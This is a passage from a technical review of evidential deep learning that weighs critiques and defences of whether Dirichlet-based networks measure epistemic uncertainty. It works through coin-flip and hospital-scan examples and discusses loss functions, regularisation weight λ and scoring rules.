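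When an input's label is certain, the measure overestimates aleatoric uncertainty instead. The true value is zero, but the prior leaves some probability on the wrong classes. With ten classes, the expected entropy at the optimum is 0.07 for λ = 0.001, 0.43 for λ = 0.01 and 1.49 for λ = 0.1. The largest possible entropy is 2.30, so at λ = 0.1 a perfectly clear image would appear highly ambiguous.

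Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods learn "spurious" aleatoric uncertainty, since the true value is a property of the data and cannot depend on λ. They are right, but the error is small at the settings they use. At their default of λ = 0.0001, the coin's expected entropy is within 0.0001 of the true value, and the expected entropy for the clear image with ten classes is 0.009.

Bayesian estimates have a similar error when data are scarce. After ten flips, the posterior is the same Beta(8, 4) as the evidential optimum at λ = 0.1, so its expected entropy is also 0.597. It rises to 0.609 after 100 flips and 0.611 after 1,000. Shen and colleagues ask for a fixed constant, which no estimate from a finite sample can be. A fairer requirement is that the estimate approach the true value as data accumulate. The Bayesian estimate does this, but the evidential optimum does so only if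 the developer lowers λ.

However, lowering λ also shrinks the epistemic score at every sample size. At λ = 0.0001, the coin's mutual information is 0.00005 even after only ten flips, when the Bayesian value is about 800 times larger. This setting therefore makes the aleatoric score accurate but the epistemic score far too low for small samples.

### Common and rare inputs

With a flat prior, the target distribution has a total evidence of

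S(x) = C + 1/λ

at every input in the training distribution. Shen and colleagues observe that S is close to 1/λ on familiar data, but they do not discuss what this implies for groups of different sizes. It means that the optimum assigns the same total evidence to an input from a common group as to one from a rare group.

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 10,000 scans of adults and 50 of children, and 70% of the scans in each group show a certain condition. For simplicity, suppose also that the scans within a group are interchangeable. Bayes' rule gives a total evidence of 10,002 for adults and 52 for children, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.063 for the probability of the condition. The evidential optimum at λ = 0.0001 has a total evidence of 10,002 for both groups. If the hospital refers scans to a radiologist when the standard deviation is large, it will treat the children's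 scans as if the network had trained on 200 times as many of them.

The vacuity score C/S is then the same for all inputs in the training distribution. Mutual information still varies slightly, because it depends on the mean as well as on S. With two classes and λ = 0.1, it is 0.040 for a fair coin and 0.035 for an input whose label is certain. This variation reflects how ambiguous the labels are, not how many examples the network has seen.

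In a real network, the score may rank a rare group and a common group correctly even though it would not at the optimum. The rare group contributes few terms to the loss, so a network whose training stops early may assign it less evidence than the common group. But the size of the difference would depend on when training stopped, and longer training would tend to remove it.

### Experiments with growing training sets

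Shen and colleagues tested four methods that use reverse KL: Belief Matching, the 2019 version of Prior Networks, Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks. They trained each method on increasingly large samples of CIFAR-10, from roughly 1,000 to 10,000 images, and measured accuracy and average mutual information on a separate test set. Accuracy rose as the samples grew, but average mutual information stayed almost constant for all four methods.

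The plots use a logarithmic scale, which can make moderate changes look small. For the coin, however, ten times as many flips reduce the mutual information to roughly a tenth, and a drop that large would span the whole distance between the two marks on the vertical axis, 0.01 and 0.1. Epistemic uncertainty about images need not fall at the same rate, but a nearly flat curve is hard to reconcile with a large gain in accuracy.

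These results support the practical conclusion more directly than they support the theorem. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target's mutual information is about 0.0004. If Shen and colleagues used this default for the plots, the marks at 0.01 and 0.1 imply that the average scores were well above the target. The likely reasons are that the test images were new to the networks and that training stopped early, probably before the total evidence had reached 10,010.

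Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial data, using points in the plane drawn from three Gaussian clusters. This test is less informative because even a small sample shows where the clusters are, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty for more data to remove. The cluster centres are at least 3.6 units apart and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classes hardly overlap. The accuracy axis runs only from 96% to 100%.

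The artificial data are more useful for the aleatoric score, because the true value is close to zero at almost every point. Shen and colleagues varied λ between roughly 0.001 and 0.1 and found that the average expected entropy changed with it, both on these data and on CIFAR-10. With three classes and no uncertainty about the label, the target formula gives 0.015 at λ = 0.001, 0.10 at λ = 0.01 and 0.47 at λ = 0.1. The plot's vertical axis is marked up to 0.4, so the measured values seem to be about the predicted size. The better agreement is plausible because a larger λ sets a lower target for the total evidence, which training can reach sooner.

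Some single-network methods avoid the flat curve. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports that the epistemic score of MoDEX, the evidential-style method it introduces, falls as the CIFAR-10 training subset grows. Yoon and Kim reported a similar fall for their flexible evidential network. These results do not show that the scores are the right size, since a score can fall too slowly or for an unrelated reason, such as more confident class predictions. *Courtroom Analogy* describes its evidence as qualitative, acknowledges that MoDEX shares the general limitations of evidential methods, and presents the score as useful for comparing inputs.

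### Comparing the width with a reference

An average over a test set reveals little about individual inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the width of the evidential distribution with a reference at each input. The reference is the spread of predictions that would result if someone could collect the training set many times and train an ordinary network on each sample. This spread shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training sample.

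They used a problem with one input variable x and two classes, in which the probability of the first class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, while the evaluation covered 0 to 1. They drew 100 fresh training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), trained a small network on each set and recorded the range of predictions. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers.

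With λ = 0.01, the evidential intervals differed substantially from the reference at all three sample sizes, especially in the half of the range without training data. Theorem 5.1 covers one of the two losses tested, the expected logarithmic loss with an entropy term. Its target at λ = 0.01 has a total evidence of 102 wherever there are training data. Where the true probability is 0.7, the resulting 95% interval extends about nine percentage points on either side, whether there are 100 training examples or 1,000.

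To check whether the mismatch came from a poor choice of λ, Jürgens and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.5 and measured the average distance between the two distributions at 100 points. The distance remained relatively large in regions with and without training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference to the pattern.

Their explanation is that λ sets an "uncertainty budget". Minimising a loss plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss with the total penalty held at a level set by λ. For the usual penalties, this fixes the sum of the epistemic uncertainty over all training points. By Theorem 5.1, an ideally flexible network gives every input the same total evidence, so it divides the budget almost evenly. The reference distribution, however, is wider where the training data constrain the predictions less.

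Standards other than the reference are also defensible. The reference depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, however, its spread is close to the Bayesian spread when N is large, because the observed frequency of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/N), or 0.014 after 1,000 flips. Under both standards, therefore, the width should shrink as N grows, but the width of the evidential optimum does not.

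### Letting λ shrink with the data

If a fixed λ is the problem, the developer could lower λ as the data set grows. For the coin, setting λ = 1/N makes the evidential optimum Beta(1 + 0.7N, 1 + 0.3N), which is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

Bengs and colleagues consider this reply and agree that a λ that decreases with N would produce the desired decline, but they object that the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. The objection is weak for the coin, because Bayes' rule gives λ = 1/N and the developer has nothing to choose.

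Their simulations illustrate the reply, apparently by accident. They simulated between 10 and 100,000 coin flips, found the second-order distribution that minimised a squared-error loss with an entropy penalty, and reported its entropy after dividing the range of heads probabilities into 1,000 bins. For a fair coin at λ = 0.1, the entropy fell steadily from 7.4 for 10 flips to 1.6 for 100,000. This appears to contradict both their conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size and the constant width that Theorem 5.1 implies.

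The explanation seems to be that the simulations added the penalty to the loss once for the whole sample instead of once per flip. In the table of results, the entropy depends almost entirely on the ratio λ/N. It is 6.530 both for λ = 0.1 with 100 flips and for λ = 10 with 10,000 flips. A bell curve with variance λ/(2N) reproduces this value, and that curve is the solution when the loss adds up the errors of all the flips but includes the penalty only once. With one penalty per flip, as in the loss that Bengs and colleagues define and that evidential networks use, the variance before truncation would be λ/2 for every N. Counting the penalty once has the same effect as dividing λ by N, so the simulations appear to have tested the repaired loss.

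The repair breaks down when there is more than one input. Suppose a developer flips one coin 990 times and another ten times, and each lands heads on 70% of its flips. The total number of flips is 1,000, so λ = 1/1,000. The optimum is then Beta(701, 301) for both coins, as if each had been flipped 1,000 times. This is nearly right for the first coin, whose posterior is Beta(694, 298). The posterior for the second coin is Beta(8, 4), so its standard deviation should be 0.131 instead of 0.014.

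Setting λ = 0.1 would give the correct posterior for the second coin but the wrong one for the first. Getting both right requires a separate weight for each input, λ(x) = 1/n(x), where n(x) is the number of observations at x. This weight counts the prior once for each distinct input, as in the correct posterior.

The developer can look up n(x) for coins, but photographs are almost all unique, so n(x) would have to stand for the number of training images similar enough to x to be informative about it. Estimating that number is most of the original problem. A developer with a good estimate could use it as the total evidence without training a network to output it.

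Posterior Networks are designed to do something close to this, since their total evidence is C plus N times an estimated density of training examples. Yet their average epistemic score barely changed in Shen et al.'s experiment.

The loss may explain this, although Shen and colleagues did not test that explanation. Training also adjusts the density, which must equal 1/(λN) at each training example to reach the target of C + 1/λ. With λ = 0.0001, this ideal density is 10 for 1,000 training images and 1 for 10,000, so the product of density and N stays the same. Setting λ = 1/N would make the total evidence grow with the data set, but the ideal density would then be 1 at every training example, whether from a common group or a rare one.

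## Is evidential uncertainty Bayesian, and what does it leave out?

No single value of λ makes the evidential optimum match a Bayesian posterior at every input, even though the derivations of most evidential losses use Bayes' rule. This is because Bayesian epistemic scores come from a posterior over models given all the data, whereas evidential losses approximate a posterior over the class probabilities at one input given one label.

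### Two posteriors

The posterior over models, p(ψ|D), uses the whole training set. For an input x, it gives the distribution p(π|x,D), which is wider the more the plausible models disagree.

The posterior over class probabilities starts from a prior over π and a single label y, counted ν times:

p(π|y) ∝ p(π)·π_y^ν.

With a Dirichlet prior this is Dir(α_0 + νe_y). Neither the weights nor the other training examples appear in it.

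A model with one weight shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the probability of a disease given a measurement x is 1/(1 + exp(−ψx)), where the true value of the weight ψ is 0.5. Suppose also that the posterior over ψ is normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard deviation to 0.1. The table shows the disease probabilities for values of ψ within one standard deviation of 0.5.

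| Measurement | Posterior over models | Posterior over models, four times the data | Evidential target, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 |
| x = 1 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.57–0.67 |
| x = 5 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.89–0.94 |

The evidential target is widest at x = 0, where every weight gives a probability of 0.5 and the models' predictions are therefore identical, and narrowest at x = 5, where their predictions differ most. The match at x = 1 is a coincidence of the chosen λ, and it disappears when the data set grows, because the last column stays the same.

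The evidential column shows the target from Theorem 5.1, Dir(α_0 + νη(x)), which is the best compromise between these one-label posteriors when the labels at x vary.

Joo and colleagues say openly that they approximate a posterior over class probabilities. They treat the class probabilities as random and keep the weights fixed, because a posterior over weights is hard to compute and a meaningful prior over weights is hard to choose for a highly non-linear network. The resulting loss takes about as much computation per example as the ordinary one.

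This kind of posterior does little to determine the width, as a remark in their paper shows. With a flat prior, the optimum for one label is **1** + e_y/λ. Joo and colleagues point out that multiplying the output by λ after training amounts to choosing a different prior. This gives λ**1** + e_y, the posterior after one ordinary label under a very weak prior. Rescaling leaves the class probabilities unchanged but can change the width greatly. For an input with two equally likely labels and λ = 0.0001, the unscaled optimum is Beta(5001, 5001), with a standard deviation of 0.005, while the rescaled one is Beta(0.5001, 0.5001), with a standard deviation of 0.35. Both are legitimate readings of the same trained network, the first treating 1/λ as a number of labels and the second treating λ as the strength of the prior.

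### The argument from missing model uncertainty

Shen and colleagues trace the problems with evidential scores to a single cause. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A proper definition of the uncertainty about π at an input must depend on the training data D.
2. In the Bayesian formula, this dependence comes from p(ψ|D), the spread of models that the data leave plausible.
3. Evidential methods put all of p(ψ|D) on one fitted network, so p(π|x,D) shrinks to that network's own output, p(π|x,ψ*).
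4. Nothing in the data then defines how wide this output should be, so the training procedure has to supply an artificial target.

They conclude that the width has no statistical meaning, and that a proper definition requires some random procedure that generates models from the data.

Part of this objection dates from the method's introduction. A reviewer of the first Prior Networks paper, published at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2018, asked why the paper discussed model uncertainty when it contained none. The reviewer wrote that putting all the probability on one set of weights removed the hierarchy the paper had just introduced, and that what remained had "very little to do with Bayes".

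The step from the third premise to the fourth needs more support than the argument gives it. The fitted weights ψ* are computed from D, so a single network's output could in principle reflect how much data there was. Distillation shows that this is possible. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trains one Prior Network to emulate a whole ensemble, so that its Dirichlet distribution describes the spread of the ensemble's predictions. At prediction time there is again only one set of weights, with p(ψ|D) concentrated at a single point. But if more data make the ensemble's members agree, their predictions spread less, and a well-trained Prior Network outputs a narrower Dirichlet distribution.

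The problem is therefore a target that doesn't reflect any spread of models, not the use of one network at prediction time. Collapsing p(ψ|D) to a single network explains why the target has to come from elsewhere. Only Theorem 5.1 shows that the usual targets don't depend on the amount of data, and it does so only for particular losses.

Shen and colleagues would probably accept this, since they recommend distillation themselves. Their claim that a random procedure is "inevitable" makes most sense as a claim about definitions. Without a spread of models to match, the width cannot be right or wrong as a measure of model uncertainty. This does not require anyone to store those models or run them on every new input.

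### Do plausible models disagree in the right places?

The proposed remedy also depends on an assumption that Shen and colleagues state openly: as the data set grows, the plausible models should come to agree on familiar inputs while continuing to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The agreement makes epistemic uncertainty vanish on familiar inputs, and the continued disagreement makes the score useful for detecting unfamiliar ones.

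That models will agree on familiar inputs is the safer of the two assumptions. If the models can represent the true class probabilities and the fitting procedure finds them, enough labels will rule out any model that is wrong on the training distribution. With neural networks, the fitting procedure may not find them exactly, because training can end at different solutions for reasons unrelated to the data.

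Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs depends much more on the choice of models. In the disease example, suppose that all the training measurements lie between −5 and 5, with enough data to reduce the standard deviation of ψ to 0.01. At x = 20, far outside that range, every plausible model gives the disease a probability above 99.99%. The models agree almost perfectly about a patient unlike any in the training set because they share a formula that allows almost no difference between their predictions there.

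A more flexible model gives the opposite result. If each unit interval of x has its own unrelated probability, then data between −5 and 5 contain no information about x = 20. The posterior there is the same as the prior, and the disagreement persists however large the training set becomes. The two results can differ even with identical training data because the analyst has made different assumptions about how inputs relate to one another.

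Neural networks fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody directly chooses where. In the iris demonstration by Ulmer and colleagues, 50 separately trained networks still favoured two species for a flower far from all the training examples. This is only one hand-picked flower, but it shows that training networks separately does not guarantee that they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Malinin and Gales had the same doubt in 2018, which was partly why they invented Prior Networks. They described the Bayesian goal in almost the same terms, as an ensemble that is consistent near the training data and increasingly diverse far from it. They argued that, for networks with tens of millions of parameters, it is difficult to choose a prior and an approximation that produce this pattern, and hard to guarantee that it will appear. They instead trained the pattern directly into one network.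 Shen and colleagues thus propose returning to the mechanism whose unreliability motivated the evidential approach. Their diagnosis may still be right, but restoring p(ψ|D) cannot be expected to fix detection by itself.

### Distributional uncertainty as a defence

A defender can reply that evidential networks were never meant to measure model uncertainty, and Malinin and Gales (2018) support this reply. They note that the Bayesian framework treats distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between the training and test data, as part of model uncertainty, but they say they will treat it as "separate from data uncertainty or model uncertainty".

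On this definition, a constant width on familiar inputs is not a defect. A photograph of a cat is equally typical of a collection of a thousand animal photographs and a collection of a million, so the score should be low in both cases. With a small λ, the evidential target makes it low in both. Shen and colleagues consider the constant width a defect because they classify distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce.

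Even if we accept this defence, a network has to learn from a finite sample which inputs are typical, and it can get this wrong. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that model uncertainty affects the estimate of distributional uncertainty, but they assume a single fitted network, which leaves that effect out. If a hospital has only 50 scans of children, its network may learn a poor estimate of what a typical child's scan looks like, and the width of the Dirichlet distribution will not reveal this.

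The defence also suits some methods better than others. Prior Networks train on out-of-distribution inputs, which are examples of the mismatch that the width is supposed to indicate. Belief Matching and the original method of Sensoy and colleagues train without such examples, so their width on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalises.

A later paper from the same group, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), makes the stronger claim that Prior Networks emulate an ensemble and give the same measures of total, data and "knowledge" uncertainty. The spread of an ensemble depends on how tightly the data constrain its members, so a score meant to reproduce that spread should depend on this too. The paper also notes that the loss function and the training data specify how a Prior Network's second-order distribution behaves, which is not true of an ensemble. Critics later made a similar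 point, although the paper presents it as a description and not as a problem.

### The stronger claim in regression

The defence does not apply to *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019), which extended the approach from classes to numerical outcomes. The paper uses "epistemic" and "model" uncertainty as synonyms and says that the variance of the network's evidential distribution estimates this uncertainty. It also says that every training example adds support to this distribution.

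Their network outputs four numbers for each input: γ, v, a and b (the paper writes the last two as α and β). The prediction is γ, the aleatoric uncertainty is b/(a − 1), and the epistemic uncertainty is b/[v(a − 1)]. Amini and colleagues interpret v as a number of "virtual observations", so more evidence should mean a larger v and less epistemic uncertainty.

The main part of the loss measures how well a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, fits the observed outcome. That curve depends on v and b only through the combination b(1 + v)/(va). Different values of v and b can therefore describe exactly the same curve:

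| v | b | Squared scale of the curve | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both rows have a = 2 and the same γ, and they fit every possible outcome equally well. Fit alone therefore cannot distinguish them, however much data there is, yet the epistemic uncertainty in the first row is five times that in the second.

The penalty, λ·|y − γ|·(2v + a), determines the choice, and it is smaller when v is smaller. If b changes with v to keep the curve the same, reducing v towards zero lowers the loss whenever there is prediction error. In the limit, all the variance counts as epistemic and none as aleatoric, even if the outcomes are pure noise and the data set is very large. Training stops before this point, so the reported scores depend on where it stops.

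Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, examined the method's theory and its performance on artificial and real data. They concluded that it is a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues infer from this that the method's empirical success is probably an artefact of optimisation, though their own theorem does not cover its loss.

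### The generalised Bayesian reading

For classification, Liu and colleagues offer a more careful defence. They use a framework that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016, which extends Bayes' rule to cases where a loss function replaces the likelihood. Given a prior p(π), a loss ℓ(π, y) and a weight w, the updated belief is the distribution q that minimises

w·E_q[ℓ(π, y)] + KL(q‖p).

The solution is q(π) ∝ p(π)·exp(−w·ℓ(π, y)). Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1. A larger w gives each observation more influence.

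If ℓ is −log π_y and w is ν, the solution is Dir(α_0 + νe_y). If ℓ is the squared error, the solution is the truncated Gaussian that Theorem 4.1 associates with the loss of Sensoy et al. Liu et al. and Shen et al. therefore derive the same distributions by nearly the same algebra, though Liu et al. call the result a generalised posterior and Shen et al. call it an artificial target.

The label "generalised posterior" is accurate for one observation. But Liu and colleagues also give the update for many observations, and it looks different. If the vector n contains the number of labels in each class, the generalised posterior is

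Dir(α_0 + νn).

Under generalised Bayesian updating with a fixed weight ν, total evidence grows with the number of labels. With ν = 0.5 and a flat prior, ten labels give a total of C + 5, and a thousand give C + 500. This updating therefore passes the test that evidential networks fail. The evidential training loss instead applies the prior afresh with every label, so the counts never accumulate. On this reading, evidential learning leaves out the accumulation of evidence across observations rather than the ordinary likelihood.

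Liu and colleagues also connect the loss to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's expected error on new data. The bound they cite adds the training error to a penalty on the divergence between a prior and a posterior over weights. They replace the two weight distributions with distributions over π at each input, and drop a term that nobody can compute. They claim only that the loss has the same structure as the bound. This similarity doesn't guarantee anything about the width of the Dirichlet distribution.

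*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning: From a Bayesian Perspective* concedes more than its title might suggest on whether evidential deep learning measures model uncertainty. It reserves "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights and proposes that the evidential score reflects distributional uncertainty instead. It also reports that its analysis agrees with the critics' finding that evidential methods do not reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero as the data grow.

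### What the mutual information expansion establishes

To support the distributional interpretation, Liu and colleagues show that the evidential score, the prior strength divided by S, behaves like mutual information when S is large. The argument uses the approximation dg(z + 1) ≈ log z + 1/(2z) for the digamma function. Inserting it into the formula for expected entropy gives

E[H] ≈ H(α/S) + 1/(2S) − C/(2S).

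Subtracting this from H(α/S), the entropy of the mean prediction, gives

I ≈ (C − 1)/(2S).

The result describes what happens if S grows, but at the evidential optimum S does not grow with the size of the training set.

The derivation also requires every α_c to become large, which doesn't happen in confident predictions. If the wrong classes keep a parameter of 1 while S grows, the mutual information approaches 0.42(C − 1)/S instead of 0.5(C − 1)/S. The gap is wider for the method Liu and colleagues propose. In their experiments, the prior strength falls towards 0.5 as evidence accumulates, which leaves 0.05 for each of ten classes. For a prediction with no evidence for the wrong classes, the mutual information is then only about a quarter of the value the expansion gives. The mutual information still falls in proportion to 1/S, but it can be quite different for two inputs with the same S.

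### The comparison with an ensemble

Liu and colleagues tested their interpretation on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They plotted the evidential score, mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution as snow, brightness changes, pixelation and noise became more severe. All three rose in a similar way, while the epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble followed what they call a "qualitatively different trend". They take this as evidence that the ensemble measures model uncertainty while the other three measure distributional uncertainty.

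Agreement between the three scores is weak evidence, because all three are roughly inversely proportional to S and so tend to rise together when S falls. The plots for clean images have the same problem. They show each score against the logarithm of S, so a close match confirms the formulas but not the interpretation.

The one real finding in the corruption plots is that the network gives less total evidence to more degraded images. But the contrast with the ensemble fits two explanations equally well. The Dirichlet distribution may measure a separate quantity that the ensemble misses, or it may fail to measure the quantity that the ensemble does measure. Choosing between these explanations would require a measure of distributional uncertainty that does not depend on S.

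The detection results in the same paper cast some doubt on the idea of a separate quantity. Liu and colleagues compare the evidential score with a much simpler one, the highest predicted class probability. For R-EDL, the variant with a tunable prior strength, both scores separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers equally well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 85.00% (100% is perfect). When CIFAR-100 images replace the house numbers, the area is 87.73% for the evidential score and 87.72% for the class probability.

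There is a simple reason for such close agreement. If a network gives evidence to only one class and the prior is uniform, then

highest class probability = 1 − u(1 − 1/C),

where u is the evidential score. The two scores then rank all inputs identically, so the evidential score contains no extra information. It can add something only when the network spreads its evidence over several classes. For the new method of Liu and colleagues, the evidential score does better on house numbers (92.56% against 89.26%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (85.42% against 88.27%), with standard deviations of between 2.5 and 6 points.

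### A variational derivation

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), Tang, Jia and colleagues make a bolder claim than Liu and colleagues. They say their derivation restores the "Bayesian legitimacy" of evidential learning, and they still call its output epistemic uncertainty.

They begin with the original method's lack of a penalty on evidence for the correct class. Tang and colleagues argue that a network trained in this way amplifies whatever it receives, and can assign a large amount of evidence even to random noise. To correct this, they treat π as a hidden variable with a Dirichlet prior and derive a lower bound on the log-probability of the label:

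log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|π)] − KL(q‖p).

Here q is the network's Dirichlet distribution and p is the prior. Maximising the right-hand side restores the full penalty on all classes. Tang and colleagues use a Gaussian likelihood, which turns the first term into the squared error, and put an adjustable weight on the penalty. Their loss is therefore the full-penalty squared error of Theorem 4.1.

The derivation is valid but covers little, because the quantity on the left does not depend on x or the network's weights. Under this model, p(y|x) is the integral of p(y|π)p(π) over π. With an ordinary categorical likelihood and a flat prior, it equals 1/C for every image. Shen and colleagues had made a similar point about Belief Matching, calling the name "ELBO loss" (for "evidence lower bound") a misnomer because the loss bounds a constant.

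That complaint about the name is arguably too strict. In variational inference, the bounded quantity is often a constant, and the bound is used to bring q close to the posterior. It matters more that the posterior here is the one over π after one label, so the derivation justifies the loss only as a way to approximate that posterior.

Tang and colleagues also give a Bayesian reason for setting α equal to the evidence plus the prior parameters. Bayes' rule adds observed counts to the prior parameters in the same way. Here the network outputs the evidence, and they acknowledge that the counts are not observed. Bayes' rule explains how to combine the evidence with a prior, but the loss still determines the size of the evidence.

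Two other parts of their method are useful in practice but do not change this conclusion. One is a final layer that computes evidence from the angle between the image's features and a learned prototype for each class. This caps the evidence, so large features alone can no longer produce extreme confidence, but the cap depends on learned constants, not on a count of similar training examples. The other is a theoretical bound on the error for new data, which is smallest when the prior parameters equal 1, the lowest value they allow. This bound can help to choose a prior, but it does not show that the resulting width measures how much remains to be learned.

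### Common ground and the dispute over words

The critics and the more careful defenders largely agree on the mathematics. Shen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues agree on the target distribution for the standard losses. They also agree that one fitted network replaces p(ψ|D) and that epistemic uncertainty does not vanish as data accumulate. Some users of the method accept these points and still use it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* uses an entropy term to spread probability over explanations that fit the clicks about equally well, and stops training early so that the distribution does not collapse to a point. It presents the resulting width as a useful proxy for uncertainty and does not claim that the loss calibrates it.

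Much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. Whether to call a posterior based on one label counted 10,000 times "Bayesian" depends on how broadly one uses the term, and whether distributional uncertainty is a kind of epistemic uncertainty depends on which paper's definitions one adopts. The terms were confusing from the start. Another of the 2018 NIPS reviewers complained that the Prior Networks paper used "model uncertainty" in two senses, even in its abstract.

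Calling the width at the evidential optimum epistemic or distributional does not affect what a hospital can do with it. The hospital cannot use the width to judge whether labelling another thousand scans of children would make predictions for children more reliable. The width may still help it detect scans unlike anything in the training set, and the lack of a posterior over models does not by itself rule that out.

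## Can labels alone teach a network how little it knows?

The losses discussed so far do not give a width that reflects how much a network has left to learn, and in 2022 Bengs and colleagues pointed out a basic obstacle to finding a loss that does. An ordinary classifier can learn the class probabilities η(x) because every label is a random draw from them. To learn a second-order distribution this way, a network would need random draws of whole probability vectors. Such data cannot exist, because each input has only one true η(x) and every draw would return the same vector. A second-order distribution describes a belief about η(x), so there is no true version of it to compare with the network's output.

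Training therefore has to score a distribution over probability vectors against a single label.

### Averaging the losses or averaging the predictions

We can average the loss over the probability vectors π in the distribution Q, or average the vectors first and compute the loss of the mean. Most evidential classifiers average the losses, while deep evidential regression averages the predictions.

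Averaging the losses favours certainty. The squared error and the logarithmic loss are both convex in π, so Jensen's inequality gives

L(E_Q[π], y) ≤ E_Q[L(π, y)].

The left-hand side is the loss of a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at the mean of Q. Shrinking Q to that point can therefore never raise the loss. After ten coin flips with seven heads, the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior is Beta(8, 4). Its average logarithmic loss on those flips is 0.655, while a point mass at 0.7 has a loss of 0.611. After a single flip that lands heads, a point mass at 1 has the lowest loss, and this distribution represents complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

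Bengs and colleagues note that the same thing happens with ordinary predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and guesses at random, choosing heads with 70% probability, will be right 58% of the time. Always guessing heads would be right 70% of the time, so scoring the guesses encourages the forecaster to hide the 30% chance of tails.

Averaging the predictions first removes this pressure, but it also makes the loss independent of the distribution's width. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) have the same mean, so they have the same loss for every label.

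Jürgens and colleagues observed both problems in the one-dimensional simulation described earlier. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, varying only the random starting weights, for up to 15,000 passes through the data. The Beta parameters were still growing when training ended if they averaged the losses without a penalty, and differed widely between networks if they averaged the predictions. An entropy penalty slowed the growth and made the networks' parameters more alike, which supports their view that the penalty mainly stabilises the optimisation.

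Count data are an exception to the second problem, because the labels do determine the width. Counts such as daily hospital admissions are commonly modeled with a Poisson distribution whose rate has a Gamma distribution. A Poisson count with a fixed rate has a variance equal to its mean, so if admissions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, the other 10 must be the variance of the Gamma distribution. But this width describes variation in the admissions themselves, so it would stay at 10 even after a century of records.

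### What a penalty changes

Evidential losses penalise narrow distributions to prevent the collapse to a point. Bengs and colleagues judged these losses by the two requirements they had set, that uncertainty falls as the sample grows and that the distribution converges on the true class probabilities. They concluded that a large penalty weight λ prevents convergence. They also claimed that when λ is positive but sufficiently small, the minimiser is a point mass for every sample size, so uncertainty cannot fall.

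Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the entropy of a point mass to zero. For a continuous distribution, that entropy is minus infinity. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for a width of 0.001, and falls without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. The loss subtracts λ times the entropy, so a point mass has infinite loss for any positive λ and cannot be the minimiser.

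The claim about small λ still fails if the heads probability is restricted to a finite grid, even though a point mass on a grid has zero entropy. With squared error, the minimiser gives each grid point a weight proportional to exp(−average loss/λ). Every weight is positive, so the minimiser is not a point mass.

The result without a penalty is unaffected, because its proof needs only Jensen's inequality. The failure to converge also still holds, in a stronger form, because Theorem 5.1 of Shen et al. implies it for every fixed positive λ.

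The requirement that uncertainty should fall with more data also fails, at least for the logarithmic loss with a flat prior, though for a different reason from the one in the faulty proof. If k of N flips land heads, this loss has its minimum at

Beta(1 + k/(λN), 1 + (N − k)/(λN)).

After one flip, the observed frequency of heads is 0 or 1, so the distribution is close to an edge, where it is narrow. More flips usually bring the frequency closer to the middle, where the distribution is wider. The table shows the expected variance for a coin with a true heads probability of 0.7.

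| Flips | Bayesian posterior | Evidential optimum, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0556 | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0170 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0171 |

The evidential variance nearly triples as the data accumulate, even though the total evidence stays at 12 throughout.

Bengs and colleagues also object that the width depends on the choice of loss. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, with λ = 0.01 and unlimited data, the ideal standard deviation is 0.023 under the logarithmic loss and about 0.040 under the squared error. A developer may have good reasons to prefer one loss for making predictions, but those reasons are unrelated to how much anyone knows about the coin.

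### Could any loss reward an honest width?

The 2022 results concern particular losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss on labels could do better. They started from proper scoring rules, which are losses that make honesty the best policy for a forecaster. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports r expects a squared error of

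0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²,

which is smallest at r = 0.7. With the absolute error, the best report would be r = 1, so that loss is not proper. A rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief has a higher expected loss.

For a second-order version, the forecaster's belief is a distribution Q over probability vectors, and the report is another such distribution, R. The forecaster expects a loss of

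E_{π∼Q}[E_{y∼π}[L(R, y)]] = Σ m_y L(R, y),

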